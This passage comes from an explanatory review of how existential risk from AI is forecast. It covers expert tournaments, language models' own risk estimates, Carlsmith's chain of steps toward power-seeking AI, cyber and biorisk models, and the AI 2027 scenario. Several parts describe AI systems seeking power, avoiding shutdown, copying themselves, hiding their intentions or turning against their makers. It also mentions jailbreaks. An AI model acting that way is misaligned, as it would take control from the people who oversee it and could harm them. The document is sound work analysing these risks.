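| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The intervals show how far the median might have moved with a different sample of similar people, not how unsure any individual was. The AI experts' interval is wide and slightly overlaps the superforecasters', so the eightfold gap between their medians is only approximate. The AI experts' 3% isn't directly comparable with the 5% in the researcher survey, because the tournament's question was about extinction by 2100, while the survey's main question had no deadline and also counted permanent disempowerment.

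Experts were more pessimistic about other dangers too. Their median estimate for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%, compared with 1% for superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%. The groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. Individuals who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that the disagreement comes partly from different general views of how fragile the world is.

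The experts weren't a representative sample of their fields, as the institute warned. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19% of superforecasters. One reader of the results suggested that the experts who agreed to spend months on such an odd project were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI might end the world soon. Researchers could test this with a personality questionnaire or by recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison.

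### Why months of debate changed so little

Few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully updating on evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they report that people strongly concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried the other participants were about the long run.

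The second finding does look like a failure to understand the other side, but the first can be explained without one. Someone who thinks the danger begins when AI greatly surpasses human ability, and who doesn't expect that for some years, will make ordinary forecasts about the near future and alarming ones about the distant future.

Some participants blamed the format. One had enjoyed many conversations in which both people learned something, but never in a comment thread with replies days apart. Another recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that most of their dozen teammates were anonymous. One pandemic forecast had taken this person about 90 minutes. The tournament may therefore have measured whether exhausted people would read hasty notes as much as whether arguments could persuade them.

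Short-term results haven't settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### The search for a crux

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and much more contact between the two sides. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, calls the project an *adversarial collaboration*, meaning that opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 concerned participants were domain experts who were recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the work, and through the effective altruism community. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

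The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so their medians shouldn't be read as the views of experts or superforecasters in general. At the start, the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. After eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many of those who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

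The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Misunderstanding isn't a good explanation either, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants also searched for cruxes, in this case questions that would usually resolve by 2030 and would shift people's estimates for 2100. To judge a candidate, you need to know how likely a person thinks the event is, and what that person would believe about 2100 if it happened and if it didn't. These numbers have to fit together. If $c$ is someone's probability that the event happens, their current estimate of catastrophe is

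$$P = c \times P_{\text{yes}} + (1-c) \times P_{\text{no}}.$$

People shouldn't expect their own probabilities to move in a particular direction on average, because if they did, they should have changed them already. But if two sides disagree about how likely the event is, each can expect the other side's probabilities to move.

Suppose a concerned participant gives the event a 60% chance, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 22% if it happens and 17% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is then 20%. A sceptic gives the event a 20% chance, and would put the risk at 0.4% if it happens and 0.05% if it doesn't, for an overall estimate of 0.12%. The gap between them is 19.9 points. If the event happens, the gap grows to 21.6 points, because the concerned participant's estimate rises by 2 points while the sceptic's more than triples but rises by only about 0.3 points. If it doesn't happen,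 the gap falls to about 17 points. If we give the event a 40% chance, halfway between their views, the expected gap is 18.8 points, so resolving the crux is expected to narrow the gap by about one point.

These numbers are invented, but the real result was similar. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI has abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between the median pair of participants. The sceptics wanted a real demonstration before accepting a theoretical danger, and several years of progress without such abilities would somewhat reassure the concerned group.

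The best crux did little to narrow the disagreement partly because the groups were waiting for different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group would learn much from near-term economic effects or progress in many AI abilities, though these are popular topics in public debate. The institute also notes that if a single question could settle a disagreement this large, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

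One of the more informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Giving weight to peers' views could be sensible, since peers may notice evidence you have missed. It also means that a group can keep the same view for a long time because each member is waiting for the others to change theirs.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer on a question that covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being.

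### What each side believes

Nearly everyone in the adversarial collaboration expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they expected very different things to follow. The concerned group thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

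The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Some argued that a system with great mental abilities would still need physical ones to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would continue to require people. They thought killing every human would be difficult even for an advanced AI, and they were more confident that society would respond to the danger in time. Many of them still regarded their own estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe as worryingly high (0.12% is about one in 830).

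The concerned group started instead from the history of human arrival, when less intelligent species often died out, including large mammals on most continents. Compared with the sceptics, they expected AI systems to develop dangerous goals more often and had less faith in society's response. They also argued that humanity's survival depends on many things going right, some of them unlikely.

That last argument reverses the usual sceptical one, in which many things must happen for extinction to occur. The probability of extinction is about 3% if it requires five independent steps with a 50% chance each, but about 41% if survival requires five independent successes with a 90% chance each.

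The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical reasoning with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that it is much use for predicting the future. A reader of the institute's summary suggested that this difference comes from the positions themselves rather than the people who hold them. The sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, but anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the future will be different, which takes a longer argument.

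Another reader accepted the explanation but thought it was no defence, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. If such an argument does not persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a reason to doubt it. This reader also suspected that people who work on AI safety have a stronger incentive than others to believe these arguments, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

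The challenge is fair, and the fact that the sceptics barely changed their estimates is some evidence against the concerned group's 20%. But good records on questions that resolve within a year or two show skill at forecasting when the past is a decent guide. The two groups mainly disagree about whether it will remain one as AI develops.

### Asking the language models

In November 2026, Kauk put the researcher survey's question to 241 language models from 33 developers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). He asked each model for a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation, and repeated every query five times. Many models let the user choose how long they reason before answering, and he tried each setting.

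The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the 1,321 human researchers who answered the same question in 2023, that range was 0% to 70%. The models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers, and competition between companies or countries in 10%.

Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. They should therefore not be counted as 241 separate votes for 10%. Developers train their models on much of the same text, including the published surveys, and use similar methods to shape what the models say. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and others may have relied on such sources without mentioning them.

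Statistics offers a way to see how much shared errors matter. If the errors of $n$ equally good estimates have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, averaging them is only as informative as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. Nobody can measure the correlation here, because nobody knows the true probability, but with so much shared training it could easily be higher.

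The models' answers also aren't fully comparable with the human survey, because the questions differed. The researchers saw only a question about extinction or disempowerment. The models' prompt then described four ways that AI could cause a disaster, with examples such as engineered pathogens and AI systems that hide their intentions. This detail could raise an estimate. Kauk used only one English prompt and asked for a number between 0 and 1, so the study can't show whether asking for "1 in X" would lower the models' answers as sharply as it lowered the public's.

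Some differences between models are harder to explain as simple repetition. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for a model costing $0.03 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text) to 13.2% for one costing $16. Expensive models are usually more capable. Their higher estimates could come from better reasoning about AI, or from larger models having memorized more of what worried people have written. Longer reasoning hardly changed a model's best estimate, but it raised the top of its interval. Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher.

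The study is good evidence that people who ask a chatbot about the risk will usually get a figure near 10%, which gives the impression of much more agreement than exists among human experts. Finding out whether the models contribute anything of their own would take a different experiment, such as training a model without the published estimates and seeing whether it still gives a similar number.

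## Modelling the causes of a catastrophe step by step

A forecaster who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5% may think that people are unlikely to build dangerous systems, or that they will build them and nearly always keep control. Readers can't tell which from the number alone. If the forecaster splits the catastrophe into steps and estimates the probability of each, readers can see which step they disagree about and which might be easiest to prevent.

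Engineers developed this method for nuclear power. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was its first large-scale use. An *event tree* starts with a problem, such as a loss of cooling water, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A *fault tree* starts from the disaster and works backward to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

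To get the probability of one path through an event tree, you multiply:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B)$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling then fails 1% of the time, and the containment building then leaks 10% of the time. The risk of a leak by this path is one in a million per year. The engineer has to estimate how often the cooling fails after a burst pipe, not on an ordinary day, because an earthquake that broke the pipe may also have damaged the pumps.

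### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applied this method to one route to existential catastrophe by 2070. The worry is that AI systems with unintended goals will try to gain power over people, since power helps with almost any goal.

His argument is about systems that beat the best humans at activities such as scientific research or political strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

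| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
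| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. He sees a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, which is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and humanity losing control for good. But in a world that has reached this step, people have already failed to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster, probably after smaller warnings. He therefore thinks the situation would look dire, though people might still get it under control.

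Modest changes to the probability of each step have a large combined effect. Raising the first five probabilities by ten percentage points each, and leaving the last unchanged, increases the final estimate from 5% to 12%. Lowering them by ten points reduces it to 1.8%. A ten-point change matters most at the least likely steps. Going from 40% to 50% raises the final estimate by a quarter, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by an eighth.

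When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, his answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he was thinking about. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave only the new total, but small increases at several steps could produce it.

Readers can also substitute their own numbers. Someone who is now certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 but keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets 7.9%. They might also change some of those figures, since the sooner such systems arrive, the less time there is to learn how to control them.

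The same arithmetic helps explain the huge gap between the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration. The sceptics' median forecast was 0.12% by 2100, although most of them expected very capable AI. If a sceptic accepts Carlsmith's first two figures, the remaining four steps need to average about 22% each to reach 0.12%, compared with about 56% in Carlsmith's version. Neither average looks extreme for a single step, but the totals differ by a factor of more than 40.

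### Do long chains make catastrophe look too unlikely?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls one objection to this method the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so an analyst can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by adding steps. Someone who never goes above 90% will give at most 53% to a chain of six steps and 28% to a chain of twelve, even if every step is practically guaranteed.

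People may also estimate the chance of a later step without fully imagining that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance overall, but the second has a 90% chance if the first happens. The chance of both is 45%. A forecaster who uses 50% for both steps gets 25%, and the error compounds as the chain gets longer.

But a short chain can leave out steps that the catastrophe requires, which makes the catastrophe look too likely. "AI systems seek power and take over" sounds like one event, though the systems might have to avoid detection, survive attempts to shut them down and defeat other AI systems. Carlsmith had a related doubt about his own argument. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such predictions are generally wrong.

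As a check, he rewrote the argument with three steps, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it in terms of people avoiding each step, in case a list of bad events encouraged pessimism. These are weak tests because he was trying to keep his answers consistent and, as he says, had got used to thinking in six steps. A more informative test would randomly assign people either the short or the long version and compare their answers.

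Another problem is that a catastrophe can happen even if one of the steps doesn't. For instance, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore regards the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for routes that skip a step. He left out other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power.

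The number of steps doesn't by itself show whether an estimate is too high or too low. Leaving out a necessary step makes it too high, and leaving out a route to catastrophe makes it too low. Failing to condition each step's probability on the earlier steps usually makes it too low when the steps tend to occur together. Carlsmith's chain is more useful for finding out where two people disagree than for its 5% estimate.

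### Cyberattacks with help from AI

Cyberattacks are a better subject for this kind of model because they happen all the time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and several of the other researchers worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and the team used the approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For each type of attack, they calculated

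$$\text{yearly loss} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 30%, the expected loss rises to about $286 million a year.

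The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of success at each step. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. They assumed that an attack fails if any necessary tactic fails. If either of two independent methods is enough, and they succeed with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the chance that at least one works is $a + b - ab$. For example, if the methods work 30% and 40% of the time, an attacker who tries both has a 58% chance of succeeding with at least one.

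The team represented each type of attack as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect each quantity to the ones that depend on it. The top quantity is an AI's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Arrows run from this score to quantities such as the number of attackers and the success of each tactic. When a new AI model comes out, an analyst can enter its score and recalculate the losses.

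To estimate losses without AI, the researchers used police, government and industry data from the last few years, and an expert reviewed each model. The data are patchy because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

Nobody has data that convert a benchmark score into extra attacks, so the researchers asked cybersecurity experts for estimates. They approached 43, and nine agreed to work on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers told the experts the hardest benchmark task an AI could solve, and the experts estimated each factor for attackers who had that AI. Ten factors and five tasks required 50 best guesses, each with a range, and the experts did a second round after a discussion. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the estimate for attackers without AI, apparently having ignored that estimate.

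For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also found that language models follow human medians well on probabilities but not on counts. In that study, however, Claude Opus 4.1 predicted a larger effect from more capable AI than the humans did, while GPT-5.1's predictions were closer to theirs, so a single adjustment may not correct for the difference between models and humans.

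The AI of 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced them in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude suggested that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But it also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data. This cut off the rare, very large losses and lowered the average, so part of the fall is probably an artefact of those ranges.

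The study's largest increase was for amateur phishing, since AI can write persuasive personal emails. That is plausible, but neither of the two benchmarks tests the ability to deceive people, so this result depends on an especially large extrapolation from test scores to harm.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which SaferAI staff helped write in 2026, describes a wider difficulty with correlations between factors. Five factors form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten form 45. Most current models treat the factors as independent, which is rarely justified. Murray and colleagues partly avoid this by making the factors depend on benchmark scores and by asking about each tactic on the assumption that the previous one worked.

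Their models also assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to AI and that defences don't improve, which would make the estimates too high. On the other hand, they exclude entirely new kinds of attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes another Bayesian network that does include defences. But the arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

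Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They hope publishing specific numbers will help experts find exactly where they disagree.

### Frequency and severity

Insurers often use a simpler model, which skips the steps and asks how often disasters happen and how much each one costs. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose adapting it to advanced AI. Total losses over a period of $t$ years are

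$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of disasters and $Z_i$ is the loss from disaster number $i$. Disasters arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, and each loss is a random draw with an average of $\xi$. Expected losses are then $\lambda \xi t$. Statisticians call this a compound Poisson process.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI disasters happen once every 50 years on average, a rate of $\lambda = 0.02$ a year, and that the average loss is $100 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion a year, or $20 billion over ten years. The chance of at least one disaster in the decade is $1 - e^{-0.2}$, or about 18%, so the most likely loss over the decade is zero.

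The average cost can also conceal large differences between disasters. If 90% of them cost $10 billion and 10% cost $910 billion, the average is still $100 billion. A government that prepared for the typical disaster would plan for a loss of $10 billion, and would face about a 2% chance each decade of a loss 91 times as large. An expected loss of $2 billion a year could also come from two accidents a year that cost $1 billion each, which an insurer could cover much more easily.

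An insurer can estimate the rate of car accidents and the average loss from past claims. Carpenter and colleagues divide AI disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. They propose that one group write detailed stories of possible disasters while a separate group of insurance specialists estimates the probability and cost of each. Repeating the process gradually turns unimagined disasters into imagined ones.

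US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A federal programme has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The request specified the explosive, the wind and the neighbourhoods affected.

Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much an analyst misses by looking mainly at past events. If the analyst counts only a fraction $\pi$ of the imagined risk, the estimate of yearly losses is too low by $(1 - \pi)\lambda\xi$. If we add to our example an imagined disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $3 trillion, expected yearly losses rise by $3 billion to $5 billion. An analyst who counts only a fifth of this added risk would estimate $2.6 billion.

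That calculation compares the analyst with the specialists, not with the truth. Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the specialists' loss estimates average out to zero, and there are no past disasters to check this against. A constant rate of disasters is also a strong assumption for AI, since new models could make disasters more common and a first disaster could lead to stricter rules. The model doesn't work for human extinction, which can't happen repeatedly and has no sensible price.

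### Epidemics that people cause

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts directly about the link between what AI can do and how much harm follows. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

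| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard was protection against *jailbreaks*, ways of tricking a model into giving forbidden help. Another was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The institute also mentions not releasing the most advanced models for public download. Experts judged the safeguards together, so we can't tell from the 0.4% figure how much any one of them would help.

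Multiplying frequency by severity gives at least 300 expected deaths a year at an annual probability of 0.3%, and at least 1,500 at 1.5%. These are minimums because the question sets only a lower limit on deaths.

The experts' median estimate of the risk is slightly higher if AI does well on a test than if half of non-experts can make a live virus, which is odd because the second seems a much bigger step toward an epidemic. The difference is small, but it suggests that the experts didn't adjust their answers precisely to each condition.

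According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute tested this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025.

Someone who learns that AI has passed the test years early can either raise their estimate of the risk or decide that the test is a poor guide to it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey in which the median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, with no sign of a fivefold increase to 1.5%. The comparison is rough, because the 77 respondents were a different mix of superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion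 of damage.

That survey accompanied a laboratory trial, so forecasters could compare one of their guesses with a measurement. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to do tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading language models with their safety filters off. The three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

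The median forecaster had predicted 27% for the group with language models and 12% for the group without. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40% for the group with language models, while superforecasters predicted 16%.

Only nine people in the trial finished, so it could have missed a real effect of the language models. People with the models generally got further through the tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes the rough doubling that forecasters expected. The forecasters' clearer mistake was to overestimate how many novices would finish.

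Language models help novices much more with written work than with lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models scored 28% on the virology test that the institute had asked about, compared with 5% for novices with only the internet. The contrast suggests that good advice isn't enough for novices who lack basic lab skills, such as keeping cells alive.

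Biologists call this practical skill *tacit knowledge*, and they disagree about how well the need for it protects the public. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too much on this protection. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult laboratory work, though making explosives isn't the same as growing viruses. The trial shows that most novices don't acquire this skill in eight weeks, but a terrorist might spend years trying.

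Sixty-five people answered again after seeing the trial results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters had overestimated the success of the group with language models fivefold, but they evidently saw laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles. They said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a later trial found a 25% success rate with language models and 5% without.

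### What is measured and what is guessed

| Model | Based at least partly on measurement | Guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's chain | None of the six probabilities | All six |
| Cyberattacks | Past attacks and losses, AI test scores | How test scores change the number, success and cost of attacks |
| Frequency and severity | Rate and cost of disasters that have happened | Rate and cost of those that haven't |
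| Epidemics | AI test scores, novices' success in a laboratory | The annual risk, and how AI and safeguards change it |

Researchers can measure what AI can do more reliably than they can estimate what people will do with it. A laboratory trial can show how many novices manage to grow a virus, but not how many people want to start an epidemic or whether a DNA company will notice a suspicious order. Multiplying the trial's result by guesses for these other steps produces a risk estimate roughly as uncertain as the guesses.

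Researchers could replace some of the guesses with measurements, but this would be expensive. They could run more trials, with larger groups and newer models, and compare people working with and without AI on individual stages of a cyberattack. Murray and colleagues think a realistic trial is impossible for other guesses, such as how a state's best hackers would use AI for espionage.

Measurements also go out of date. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so their trial is weak evidence about models from late 2026. As criminals start to use AI routinely, it will become harder to find recent attacks that show what they could do without it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* concludes that trials with recruited participants may then be the only way to estimate how much AI adds.

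## Writing scenarios of how events could unfold

A scenario forecast describes who acts, in what order, and how much time they have to change course. A chain of probabilities like Carlsmith's estimates how likely each step toward a catastrophe is but leaves out these details. In the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal an American company's most advanced AI model in February 2027. The President orders extra security shortly before the theft, but too late to prevent it.

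A minister who reads the story can see that someone would have to improve the company's security well before the theft, and can ask whether anyone is doing so.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with four co-authors. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, a research organisation. Thomas Larsen had founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. The fourth co-author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

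The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which people play governments or companies and respond to one another's moves.

AI 2027 bases its events up to the end of 2026 mostly on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI begins to speed up AI research, and AI 2027 says that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in its story.

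The plot depends on this feedback. In early 2026, a fictional company called OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. By March 2027, it runs 200,000 copies of an AI that writes code better than any human. The copies do the work of 50,000 top programmers at 30 times normal speed, but OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because other parts of the research become bottlenecks. By the end of the year, its AI is better than humans at everything.

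The story splits in late 2027, when a small committee has to decide whether to keep using an AI that seems to be working against its makers. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee pauses and people regain control of AI, but a few of them end up with enormous power. The team wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

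### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

The main trade-off in writing scenarios, as Lifland described it on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026), is that vague claims are more likely to be true, but working through a specific story can be valuable even if that story is unlikely.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI automates most programming by a certain date. If it does, there is a 50% chance that a foreign state steals the system, and if that happens, a 50% chance that the victim retaliates with cyberattacks. The probability of the whole story is

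$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 10\%.$$

Yet the story may seem more believable than the claim about programming alone, because the theft explains the retaliation and both are easy to picture.

The *conjunction effect* is people's tendency to judge a combination of events to be likelier than one of the events alone. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it on people attending a conference for professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, even though the combination can't be likelier than the suspension alone.

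Dismissing an outcome because one story about it is improbable would also be a mistake. If ten different stories lead to the same disaster, each has a 3% chance, and no two of them can both happen, the chance of disaster is 30%. Readers of *AI 2027* can instead ask which events its endings depend on. The endings depend on AI taking over most AI research, but probably not on a theft in February.

### The timeline model and its critics

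The date in the title is based partly on a quantitative model of when a company will develop a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

One version of the model extended a trend measured by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR rates the difficulty of a programming task by how long it takes a skilled person. The length of the tasks AI could handle had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months since. The other version estimated when AI would reach the top score on a benchmark, then added time for the differences between benchmark tasks and real work. Their median forecasts were 2027 and 2028.

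In June 2025, a pseudonymous critic called titotal objected to an assumption behind many of the model's simulated futures, that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, then $n$ doublings take

$$d\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 10d\,(1 - 0.9^n).$$

This total can never exceed $10d$. If the first doubling takes four months, AI will be able to do tasks of unlimited length within 40 months, whatever it can do today.

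An AI that starts with 15-minute tasks needs about 13 doublings to reach tasks that take a working year. That takes 52 months at a steady four months per doubling, and 30 months if the doublings speed up. An AI that starts with 15-*second* tasks needs about six more doublings, which add two years at the steady rate but only five months at the accelerating one. The accelerating forecast therefore depends little on AI's current abilities and heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

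One argument for acceleration is that an AI that can do month-long jobs may need few new skills to do year-long ones. The authors kept the assumption of acceleration but withdrew a different argument for it. They also agreed that a graph they had shared didn't show a typical result of the model. They defended their guess about the highest possible benchmark score as better than fitting no curve. In July 2025, their changes to the model pushed its median back by a year and a half.

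FutureSearch (2025), a company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's nonprofit, released a new model at the end of 2025. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead accepted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that extending METR's trend had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what length of task corresponds to fully automated programming, and different assumptions about acceleration can produce vastly different dates.

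They preferred to start from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation would mean an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting full automation in May 2028. If the uplift were only 1.04, which he thought was about the lowest plausible value, the same calculation would put it in the spring of 2030.

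Predictions based on task length, uplift and company revenue were similar, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views.

### Grading the story against events

*AI 2027* contains enough specific claims for its authors to check them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, concluded that progress on the numerical predictions was at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. Some of the results were:

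| | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

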